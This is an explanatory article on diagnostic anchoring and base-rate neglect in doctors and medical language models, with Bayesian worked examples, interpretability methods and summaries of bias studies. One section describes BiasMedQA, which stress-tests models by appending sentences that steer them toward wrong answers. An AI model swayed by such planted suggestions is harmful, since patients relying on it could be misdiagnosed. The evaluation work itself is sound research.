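# Can interpretability detect anchoring and base-rate neglect inside medical language models?

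## What are anchoring and base-rate neglect, and what would count as finding them inside a model?

Anchoring and base-rate neglect are errors in judging probability. Anchoring means giving an early or salient piece of information more weight than it deserves, so that later evidence changes the judgement too little. Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is in the first place. Doctors make both errors when they diagnose patients, and a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, may make them too when it answers a medical question. Researchers can record every number a model computes while producing an answer, which they cannot do with a doctor. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those numbers mean. To look for a biased judgement among them, researchers first need a standard for an unbiased one.

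### How far should a finding move a diagnosis?

A patient's complaint seldom points to one disease, so doctors work from a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the findings, each with some probability. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes a cycle in which clinicians gather information, revise the probabilities and narrow the list. When one or two candidates remain, clinicians check whether the leading one explains the findings. They can treat the patient once the uncertainty is low enough to make a good decision, even if they aren't certain of the diagnosis.

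Bayes' rule fixes how far each finding should move the probabilities. Its most convenient form uses odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 20% is odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate, which is the probability of the condition in the relevant group of patients before anyone considers this patient's findings. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a finding is if the patient has the condition than if not. The posterior is the probability of the condition after the finding, and it equals the posterior odds divided by one plus those odds. In a neurology example from *Bayes at the Bedside* (Zettl and Hecker, 2026), a blood marker with a likelihood ratio of 2.7 raises the probability that a patient's multiple sclerosis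 is active from 30% to about 54%.

To see the role of the base rate, suppose a test comes back positive in 90% of patients with a disease and 10% of patients without it. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. A family doctor uses the test in a clinic where 2% of patients with this complaint have the disease, and a specialist uses it in a clinic where 20% do.

- At a base rate of 2%, the prior odds are 0.02/0.98 ≈ 0.0204. Multiplied by 9 they become 0.184, which is a probability of about 16%.
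- At a base rate of 20%, the prior odds are 0.25. Multiplied by 9 they become 2.25, which is a probability of about 69%.

Counting patients gives the same result. Of 1,000 patients in the family doctor's clinic, 20 have the disease, and 18 of those test positive. Another 98 of the 980 patients without the disease also test positive. So 18 of the 116 patients who test positive have the disease, or about 16%.

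So the same test result should leave the specialist fairly confident and the family doctor still doubtful. Someone who gives much the same answer in both clinics is neglecting the base rate, whether that answer is 16%, 69% or 90%. With real tests, the gap between the two correct answers can be wider. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, takes one positive result on a blood test for prostate cancer and assumes a prior of 80% for a man of 80 and 0.5% for a man of 25. The probability of cancer is then 97% for the older man and under 5% for the younger.

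Holding the ratio at 9 in both clinics is a simplification. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies in which a larger share of people without the disease tested positive where the disease was more common. In a modelling exercise in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, likelihood ratios changed as much as tenfold with prevalence. A test case therefore has to give the ratio for each clinic. Otherwise, a reader may depart from the formula because they know something about the test.

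### Errors that come apart

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes a classic demonstration of base-rate neglect. People read personality sketches and judged how likely each was to describe an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the sketches came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others that the group held 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have differed between the two conditions by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, but people gave essentially the same answers in both. They used the base rate correctly when they had no sketch, but put the probability at 50% when given a sketch that carried no information about the person's job.

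Tversky and Kahneman tested anchoring by spinning a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects and asking whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below the number it landed on. The subjects then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65, and paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

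Anchors in a hospital are usually less arbitrary. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (Martínez and Martínez, 2026) lists a triage label, a preliminary test result and another clinician's first impression as anchors. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* describes anchoring in Bayesian terms, as a doctor's posterior staying too close to its starting value.

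Premature closure, a different failure, is committing to a conclusion before there is enough evidence for it. In *Clarifying the muddle*, Amoretti and Lalumera (2026) quote the motto "when the diagnosis is made, the thinking stops". Premature closure often accompanies anchoring, as it did in the simulated emergencies of *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, but either can occur without the other.

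A second test shows how they separate. Let it be as accurate as the first, and let it come back negative. Its likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which exactly cancels the first result and returns each patient to the base rate. (This assumes that the two tests err independently, which Zettl and Hecker warn against taking for granted with real markers.) Four judges read both results in order:

| Judge | 2% clinic | 20% clinic |
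|---|---|---|
| Weighs everything correctly | 16%, then 2% | 69%, then 20% |
| Neglects the base rate and starts from even odds | 90%, then 50% | 90%, then 50% |
| Anchors on the first result and counts the second as 1/3, not 1/9 | 16%, then 6% | 69%, then 43% |
| Closes early and never reads the second result | 16% | 69% |

The judge who neglects the base rate responds fully to late evidence. The anchored judge uses the base rate correctly but gives the second test half the weight it should have on the logarithmic scale. The judge who closes early weights the evidence correctly but stops before reading the second result. Someone who read that result and gave it no weight would reach the same final answer, so the final answer cannot separate extreme anchoring from premature closure. Martínez and Martínez criticize studies of doctors on similar grounds. A first impression may persist because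 of anchoring or because of confirmation bias, the selective search for supporting evidence, and many experiments cannot distinguish the two.

The literature sometimes confuses base-rate neglect with its opposite, relying too much on the base rate. The National Academies illustrate neglect with a clinician who diagnoses acid reflux because it is common and so misses a heart attack, but that clinician has, if anything, made the opposite error. Their clearer example involves headache, sweating and a racing heart, the classic signs of a rare tumour called pheochromocytoma. A clinician who matches these signs to the disease will overestimate its probability, because most patients with high blood pressure do not have it.

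### From text to activations to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in a large model. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, write each layer as two additions:

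x′ = x + attention(x)

next x = x′ + feed-forward(x′)

The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at the word "diagnosis" can take in information from "chest pain" forty words earlier. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. Researchers often picture it as a memory that matches a pattern and adds whatever the model has learned to associate with it. The model's activations are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, those words are outputs of earlier steps and inputs to later ones, not a direct record of the activations.

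In the models that Zhang and colleagues describe, the activations at each position depend only on the text up to that point. If a case gives the base rate, then the first result, then the second, later sentences can't change the activations at the end of earlier ones. This is useful for studying diagnosis because a researcher can take a reading after every finding, much as one might ask a doctor for an updated probability after each line of the notes.

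### What the tools can prove

Researchers take such a reading with a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the activations. For a diagnosis, the probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each condition and converts the sums into probabilities, which are the decoded belief. Researchers keep the probe simple because, if only a complex one succeeds, the model may hold the information needed to compute the quantity without representing the quantity itself, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) explains.

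In diagnosis even a linear probe runs that risk. Take logarithms, and Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

Suppose a model stores the base rate along one direction in its activations and the strength of the finding along another, but never combines them. A linear probe trained on correct posteriors can add the two itself, and so produce a correct posterior that the model never computed. A probe can therefore show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For this reason, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which should then be tested by intervention.

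A feature is a direction in the activations that responds to a recognisable concept, such as chest pain. Single entries of the activation vector tend to respond to several unrelated things, because models represent more concepts than the vector has entries. Researchers often separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few items from a much larger dictionary. A transcoder does something similar for the computation inside a block. An active feature for a disease is evidence that the concept plays some part in the processing, but it does not show what probability the model assigns to the disease.

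Activation patching tests whether particular activations affect a model's answer by copying them from one run into another. In the two-clinic case, one could run the model once with a base rate of 2% and once with 20%, copy the activations at the base-rate sentence from the second run into the first, and check whether the answer rises from 16% towards 69%. If it does, those activations carry base-rate information that affects the answer, at least for this pair of prompts. A negative result is less conclusive, because the information may reach the answer by another route. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which patches models as they process computer code, cautions that results also depend on the choice of prompts, the size of the part of the model patched and the measure of change in output.

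Steering changes a model's activations during a run to change its output, usually by adding a chosen direction at a chosen strength. *CBMAS* (2026) treats it as a controlled intervention whose strength and depth can be varied. According to *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024), steering interventions are close to those researchers use to check whether a probe has found something causal. Successful steering proves that a direction can change the answer, but not that the model relies on that direction without steering.

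### A wrong answer, a wrong weighting and an unused one

Suppose a model answers "about 70%" in both clinics. A behavioural test, which looks only at inputs and outputs, can show that this answer is wrong in the 2% clinic, though a test that used only the 20% clinic would have missed the error. The error could still have either of two internal explanations. The belief decoded from the activations may be near 70% in both clinics, which would suggest that the model weighted the evidence wrongly and left the base rate out of its judgement. Or the decoded belief may be 16% in the 2% clinic and 69% in the 20% clinic, while the answer stays at about 70% in both. The model would then resemble Tversky and Kahneman's subjects, who had the base rate but did not use it.

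We can divide anchoring in the same way. If a model still answers 69% after the negative second test in the 20% clinic, its decoded belief may not have changed, or it may have fallen to 20% without affecting the answer.

The hardest of these cases to establish is one in which the model computes the right weighting but doesn't use it in its answer. The probe may have computed the weighting itself. The usual check is to intervene on the belief and see whether the answer changes, but that can't settle the question here, because the answer would stay the same whether the model ignores the belief or the belief exists only in the probe. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs another output that the belief does affect, such as the model's choice of the next test or its reply to a differently worded question about the same patient.

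## What does research on doctors show about the two errors?

Researchers have to infer what doctors believe from the tests they order, the diagnoses they give and the probabilities they state. Most studies of bias in diagnosis use written cases, often with a few dozen trainees at one hospital. The largest study of anchoring used real patients' records instead.

### One phrase in a triage note

When someone with heart failure arrives at an emergency department short of breath, the likely cause is worsening heart failure, but it could also be a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 such visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals between 2011 and 2018, all by patients already diagnosed with heart failure. Before the doctor saw the patient, a triage nurse recorded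 a short reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure in 4.1% of visits.

Ly and colleagues compared visits to the same doctor and adjusted for the patients' age, medical history and vital signs:

| | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tested for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| Average time to that test | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Given a blood test for heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
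| Clot diagnosed during the visit | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% |

The case for anchoring rests on the last two rows. If patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had a lower risk of a clot, doctors would have been right to test them less, and clots should have turned up less often in that group over the following month. But they turned up at about the same rate in both groups. Doctors found 2 of the 43 clots during the visit itself when the note mentioned heart failure, and 231 of 1,081 when it didn't.

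Two clots is a small number, and the 30-day comparison is imprecise enough that the risk could be about a fifth lower in the patients whose note mentioned heart failure. Those patients also looked less like clot cases, since only 14% had a heart rate above 100, compared with 21% of the others. Ly and colleagues adjusted for heart rate, but the data did not include other signs, such as coughing up blood. It is also unclear what the doctors anchored on, because a patient who tells the nurse that it is "my heart again" will probably tell the doctor the same thing. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?* (2023), a reply to critics, Ly and Song agreed that earlier anchoring research had used numerical anchors, as the wheel-of-fortune experiment did, and that controlled experiments would be useful.

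Nobody asked these doctors for a probability, either. The records show that they tested less, which isn't quite the same as believing a clot was less likely. A tester can fix both problems by using two written cases that differ only in whether they include the phrase, and asking for a probability as well as a decision.

### Planting a diagnosis

In one experiment described in *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making*, residents (doctors in specialist training) diagnosed written cases that had a distracting feature at the start, at the end or not at all. The feature strongly suggested a diagnosis unrelated to the patient's problem. Residents did significantly worse on the cases that included it.

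Availability bias means overrating a diagnosis because it comes to mind easily. It is a different error from anchoring, but it may explain where an anchor comes from. Mamede, van Gog and colleagues (2010) tested for it in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*. Thirty-six residents in Rotterdam first judged the diagnoses given for six cases. They then diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier ones but had a different correct answer. Second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the look-alikes and 2.19 on the others. First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 on the look-alikes and 1.42 on the others, so there was no overall effect. Both groups did better on the look-alikes when they went back over the findings systematically.

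Reading about a disease may lead doctors to misdiagnose cases that resemble it. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease and diagnosed a set of cases six hours later. Their accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.56 for cases that resembled that disease and 0.70 for cases that resembled a disease they had not read about.

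These effects don't always replicate. Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, applied the 2010 method to 117 residents, more than three times the original number, at three hospitals and found no significant bias.

Differences in knowledge might explain the mixed results. Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues (2020), in *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, ran a similar experiment with 62 residents and then tested how well each could recognise the findings that distinguish look-alike diseases. They split the residents into two equal groups by score and counted how often, in four cases, a resident wrongly gave the planted diagnosis:

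| | After seeing the planted disease | Without seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-knowledge residents | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Higher-knowledge residents | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Exposure had no overall effect here either, and the increase in the lower-knowledge group fell just short of significance (p = 0.06). But the effect of exposure differed between the groups (p = 0.03). The two groups spent about the same time on the cases, which counts against the idea that the better-informed residents resisted by thinking longer.

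The researchers in that experiment didn't assign knowledge at random, so something else about the better-informed residents could have protected them. An earlier trial in Brazil, *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, addressed this by teaching residents the knowledge. Ninety-one residents practised telling apart the diseases that cause one of two complaints, chronic diarrhoea or jaundice, a week before researchers tried to bias them. According to Mamede and colleagues, the training made residents less susceptible to availability bias.

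The right-hand column of the table shows that lower-knowledge residents made the look-alike error an average of 0.61 times even when they had not been exposed to that diagnosis beforehand. Nearly two-thirds of their errors after exposure would therefore probably have happened anyway, so a tester who attributed all of them to bias would overstate its effect almost threefold.

### How a leading diagnosis distorts the next finding

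A final diagnosis doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Kostopoulou, Russo, Keenan and colleagues (2012) followed physicians' reasoning one finding at a time in *Information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*. The 102 physicians read three cases, each with two competing explanations. For example, one patient's fatigue could come from diabetes or depression.

Each case opened with findings that favoured one of the two diagnoses. The physicians then saw a series of findings that favoured neither. After each one, they rated which diagnosis it supported and updated their overall judgement. A control group of 36 physicians rated the same findings in scrambled order, outside the cases, so they had no leading diagnosis. Distortion is the gap between a physician's rating and the control group's average, counted as positive when it favours the diagnosis the physician already preferred.

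A neutral finding has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. The physicians tended to read neutral findings as support for whichever diagnosis they already favored, and did so more when they believed in it more strongly. On a 21-point scale, the average distortion was 1.04 points among physicians with over ten years in practice and 1.78 among the rest.

The likelihood ratio should depend only on the finding and the diseases, but here it also depended on what the physician already believed. Physicians can therefore become more confident in a diagnosis they favored early because of evidence that should not affect their confidence, which goes beyond giving later evidence too little weight.

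The third case ended with findings that pointed the other way. The other half of the physicians had seen these findings first, so by the end both halves had seen the same facts in different orders. Among physicians who initially leaned the way the opening findings pointed, 56% stayed with that diagnosis. This is weak evidence that order mattered, because half the physicians started towards each diagnosis, and about 50% would have stayed if order had made no difference. Better evidence is that physicians who distorted more were more likely to stay (an odds ratio of 1.4).

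Still, the design lets a tester detect an undue effect of early evidence without knowing the correct answer. By Bayes' rule, the same facts should lead to the same probabilities in any order, provided the order carries no information.

How researchers ask doctors to rate findings can change the doctors' reasoning. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, had 50 family doctors think aloud while they rated findings. Half used a single scale that ran from one diagnosis to the other, and half rated the support for each diagnosis separately. Doctors with separate scales spoke against the trailing diagnosis on 26% of findings, compared with 7% for the single scale. They also spoke against the leading diagnosis more often (14% versus 3%). Rating each diagnosis separately seems to have made doctors question both.

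In practice, doctors may not make step-by-step ratings. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation*, Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney let 84 family physicians gather the information themselves. The case could have been a heart problem or a muscular one, and the physicians should have considered the heart problem because it could be fatal. Yet 47 of them gave only the muscular diagnosis. Nurek and Kostopoulou cite this as evidence that distortion occurs without step-by-step ratings. A tester can check whether the ratings affect the results by running some cases with the intermediate questions and some without.

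### Reading a bias back from a bad outcome

Much of premature closure's reputation as a cause of diagnostic error comes from *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005), which examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. Thirty-three of the patients had died. Cognitive problems contributed to 74% of the errors and organisational problems, such as poor communication, to 65%, so many cases involved both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

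The review contained only errors, so it left out doctors who settled on a diagnosis early and were right. It therefore can't show how often settling early does harm. Speed alone is a poor sign of a wrong diagnosis. In the experiment by Staal and colleagues, residents averaged 115 seconds on the diagnoses they got right and 129 seconds on those they got wrong. Stephen Pauker and John Wong wrote in an editorial on the 2010 availability experiment that the study left open how to identify when a mental shortcut "becomes a bias that impairs reasoning", as quoted by Reuters Health in *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors* (2010).

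Reviewers who work back from an error also know how the case ended. In *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017) tested whether knowing the outcome affects which biases reviewers find. They asked 37 physicians, all members of a society devoted to improving diagnosis, to identify the biases in eight ambiguous written cases. The physicians could not agree on which biases were present, and they found twice as many when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong.

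People who look for biases tend to find them. In *A Resident Morbidity and Mortality Conference Curriculum*, 24 residents each presented a case and used a reference list to name the biases in it. All found at least one, the average was 3.7 per case, and half named anchoring. Eleven also reported gaps in their knowledge.

In *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016), Norman, Monteiro and colleagues accept that experiments can induce biases, but argue that nobody has established how much biases contribute to real diagnostic errors. They also report that teaching doctors to recognise biases doesn't reduce errors, while helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

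A case from Graber's review, which Mamede and colleagues discuss, shows why biased reasoning is hard to distinguish from missing knowledge. A doctor diagnosed sepsis in a patient with a raised white cell count, although the count had been stable and the patient had a bone marrow disorder that could account for it. A reviewer might say the doctor gave a salient finding too much weight, but perhaps the doctor didn't know the disorder could raise the count and weighed the finding sensibly given what they knew. In terms of Bayes' rule, a doctor who has learned the wrong likelihood ratio can give the same answer as one who knows the right ratio but fails to apply it.

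More recent hospital data are ambiguous in the same way. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* covers 347 patients admitted to Swiss hospitals in 2022, whether or not anything had gone wrong. Reviewers found a diagnostic error in 52 of them, and in 40 of those cases the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. They may have stopped looking too soon, or the diagnosis may never have occurred to them.

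Norman and colleagues are right that reviews of past errors can't settle how much harm biases do. Their evidence from training supports the knowledge view less strongly, because a person can know about a bias and still have it. The 2020 experiments suggest that the two explanations are partly compatible, since a planted diagnosis may mislead mainly doctors who don't know which findings would rule it out. To tell ignorance from bias, a tester has to check separately whether someone knows the relevant fact, as Mamede and colleagues did, and then whether they use it in the case.

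### What doctors do with a base rate

Researchers can test the use of base rates more cleanly, because the numbers in the question determine the right answer. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results*, Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys (1978) asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals one such question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%. What is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease, if nothing else is known about them?

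Out of 1,000 people, one has the disease and about 50 of the others test positive, so the answer is about 2%, assuming the test catches every case, which the question did not state. Eleven of the 60 got it right. The most common answer, from 27 of them, was 95%. Thirty-six years later, Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues put the question to 61 doctors and students in Boston (*Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, 2014). Fourteen got it right, and 27 answered 95%.

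People can arrive at 95% in two ways, so the answer alone doesn't show how they reasoned. Someone who ignores the base rate and starts from even odds multiplies them by a likelihood ratio of 1/0.05 = 20, which gives odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%. Someone else may reason that a test that is wrong 5% of the time must be right 95% of the time. That confuses the chance of a negative result in a healthy person with the chance of disease after a positive result.

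A problem in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Clinical Medicine* (Eddy, 1982) better distinguishes two ways of leaving out the base rate. A woman has a 1% chance of breast cancer before a mammogram, which is positive in about 79% of women with cancer and about 10% of women without it. After a positive result, her chance of cancer is about 8%. Someone who started from even odds instead of 1% would say 89%. Someone who confused the chance of a positive result given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive result would say 79%. By Eddy's informal account, about 95 out of 100 doctors answered around 75%, which is close to 79%, and Eddy concluded that they had made the second mistake. To separate the two mistakes, a problem should not use a medical test that is equally accurate in people with and without the disease, because both mistakes then give the same answer.

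The arithmetic may be part of the difficulty. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students similar problems in either percentages or natural frequencies, meaning counts of people. In the count version of Eddy's problem, 10 of 1,000 women have cancer and 8 of those 10 test positive, as do 95 of the 990 women without it. Solving it only requires dividing 8 by (8 + 95), because the counts already include the base rate. Students reasoned correctly in 16% of the percentage problems and 46% of the count problems. When the same researchers tested 48 physicians in 1998, the correct shares were 10% and 46%. So some of the people who fail with percentages can use a base rate, but more than half the answers were wrong even with counts.

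All these problems state the base rate. In a clinic, doctors have to supply it themselves. Morgan and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, asked 553 US practitioners, most of them doctors, about four described patients. The table gives their median estimates, with the range that published evidence supports in brackets:

| | Before the test | After a positive result |
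|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) |
| Breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) |
| Cardiac ischaemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) |

The practitioners' estimates were too high both before and after a positive result. For pneumonia, most of the error was present before the X-ray. The evidence gives a positive chest X-ray a likelihood ratio of about 2.6, and applying that ratio correctly to their starting estimate of 80% gives 91%, not far from their final estimate of 95%. For cardiac ischaemia, the practitioners also misjudged the test. Their answers implied a likelihood ratio of 21 for a positive exercise stress test, but the evidence supports 2 to 2.7.

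Base-rate neglect doesn't describe the pneumonia result well. These practitioners may have given full weight to a starting probability that was wrong, because they either misjudged how common pneumonia is or made too much of the patient's symptoms. Someone who saw only the final 95% could easily have called it neglect. The error could be located only because the practitioners were also asked for an estimate before the test result.

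In *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, Koehler (1996) reviewed experiments, mostly not about medicine, and argued that people usually give base rates some weight rather than ignoring them. The weight depends on the task. For example, people use base rates more when they have learned them from experience or when the information about the individual case is weak. Koehler also questioned whether the stated base rate is always the right prior, since a doctor may have good reason to think that a patient doesn't belong to the group the figure describes.

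If Koehler is right, a tester should measure how much weight a base rate gets rather than ask whether it gets any. One way is to put a weight w on the prior:

log posterior odds = w × log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

A weight of 1 is correct and a weight of 0 is complete neglect. Suppose that after a positive test, people answer 40% for the clinic with a 2% base rate and 69% for the clinic with a 20% base rate. The odds in their answers differ by a factor of about 3.3, when they should differ by a factor of 12.25. On the logarithmic scale that makes w about 0.5, so these people give the base rate roughly half the weight they should. Showing the two versions to different people is safer, because someone who sees both will notice that only the base rate has changed, and Koehler found that people use base rates more when an experiment draws attention to them in this way.

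## Do language models anchor and close too early in clinical tests?

Experiments that plant a wrong diagnosis are easier to run on language models than on doctors, because a researcher can give a model the same case with and without the planted diagnosis, and the first run won't affect the second. Several groups have run such tests and reported anchoring, premature closure or both, but those terms describe some of the results poorly.

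### A sentence that names the wrong answer

Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) built an early test called BiasMedQA in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They took 1,273 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence after each case that pointed to a wrong answer. The sentence had seven versions, each representing a different bias. For recency bias, the researchers told the model that it had recently given a similar patient the wrong diagnosis. For confirmation bias, they told it that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer.

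All six models lost accuracy. Averaged over the seven sentences, GPT-4 dropped 5.1 points from 72.7%, and Llama 2 70B dropped 20.1 points. Accuracy fell most when the added sentence attributed the wrong answer to most colleagues. A short warning about the bias recovered 3.5 to 6.5 points in every model but one.

The confirmation sentence comes closest to testing for anchoring, because it refers to an earlier judgement. It reduced accuracy the least on average, and lowered GPT-4's by only 0.2%. But even that sentence came after the case, so the model received all the evidence before the suggestion.

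Some of the sentences also carry real information. If doctors usually diagnose a set of symptoms as one disease, that disease deserves a higher probability, and a colleague's opinion is also evidence. A model should give such hints some weight, but BiasMedQA doesn't measure how much is right, so it is best read as a test of how easily a suggestion sways a model.

### Gaining from new information

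Those models are now several generations old, and newer ones have done well on real patients. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 and two senior physicians the records of 76 emergency patients in Boston. Each produced a differential diagnosis at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the answers without knowing which came from the model. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer contained the correct diagnosis or one very close to it:

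| | At triage | After the emergency doctor's assessment | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

A model that stuck to its first impression would not improve like this. o1 missed 25 diagnoses at triage and 14 on admission, so it must have corrected at least 11 of those 25 misses, or 44%. The same calculation gives at least 53% for the first physician and 39% for the second. By this rough measure, o1 was about as able to correct an early miss as the physicians were.

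That doesn't rule out anchoring, since the doctors may have anchored too. The task was also forgiving because nobody had to settle on one answer or act on it. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the participants were giving second opinions, not making decisions in real time. A list that includes the right disease also doesn't show how much weight the model gave it.

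### Triage, one exchange at a time

The most detailed argument that models anchor comes from a different clinical task, triage, in which a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs care. Most US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to level 5 (least urgent). Earlier evaluations gave models the finished record. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead showed six models progressively longer portions of a conversation between nurse and patient.

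The models first saw the opening four turns, in which the patient gives the chief complaint, the main reason for coming in. They then saw 25%, 50%, 75% and finally all of the remaining turns, and assigned a level each time. Another language model generated 425 of the conversations from real patients' records, and two emergency clinicians wrote 50 more.

Srirag and colleagues scored the models by their agreement with the correct levels, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The penalty grows with the square of the error, so placing a level 1 patient in level 5 costs sixteen times as much as placing them in level 2. These are the scores for the 425 generated conversations:

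| | Finished record | First four turns | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 |

None of the six models improved noticeably after reading the rest of the conversation. Five scored slightly lower at the end than after four turns, although only the two Qwen models' declines were clearly more than noise. All six scored higher on clinician-written conversations, between 0.48 and 0.63 at the end, but again gained nothing reliable from the later turns. Turning on the models' reasoning modes, asking for a step-by-step plan and taking a majority vote over five answers rarely helped and often lowered the scores.

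In a second experiment, the models could choose at each checkpoint whether to assign a level or wait. Three clinicians did the same for 50 of the generated conversations. The clinicians tended to wait for the later turns, and their agreement with the correct levels was 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 0.295. The clinicians had between three months and two years of emergency department experience, so unusual expertise on their part can't explain the model's low score. Their high agreement also shows that the conversations contained enough information to find the right level.

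In the full set of conversations, every model committed to an answer by the halfway point at least two-thirds of the time. This looks like premature closure, but it can't explain most of the gap, because the best score on the full set was still only 0.457 when the researchers made the models read everything.

### Anchored, or moving the wrong way?

To find out which parts of the conversation mattered, Srirag and colleagues removed, delayed or shuffled turns. Shuffling all the turns lowered agreement by 0.09 to 0.25 at the first checkpoint. That is unsurprising, because the model then saw four random turns instead of the complaint. The scores after the whole conversation are more informative:

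- Shuffling the turns changed the final score by at most 0.025 in any model.
- Moving the opening turns to the end changed it by at most 0.034.
- Deleting the opening turns lowered it by 0.04 to 0.09 in three of the six models, with no clear effect in the others.
- Deleting up to half of the later turns changed it by at most 0.023.

Only the deletion of the opening turns had an effect that the researchers could distinguish from zero. If the models had been anchoring on whatever they read first, shuffling should have changed the final scores as well. The results suggest instead that the models relied on what the complaint said, wherever it appeared, and made little use of the rest. (An unchanged overall score can still hide changes in individual patients' levels, so the test doesn't exclude order effects altogether.)

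Some reliance on the complaint is reasonable, since the triage rules use it, together with vital signs, to identify the two most urgent levels. The later turns also repeat much of the complaint, and the models could write a fair approximation of it from those turns alone. This may be why deleting the opening did so little harm in the end.

Srirag and colleagues also measured the probability that the four models with publicly available weights gave to the correct level. They expressed it as surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a higher number means a lower probability. A model that spread its probability evenly over the five levels would score ln 5, or about 1.61.

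Surprisal rose by between 0.74 and 1.82 from the first checkpoint to the last, so the typical probability of the correct level fell to between a half and a sixth of its value after four turns.

The models moved a long way in the wrong direction, whereas anchoring alone would have made them move too little in the right one. This looks more like how physicians distorted neutral findings in the study by Kostopoulou and colleagues.

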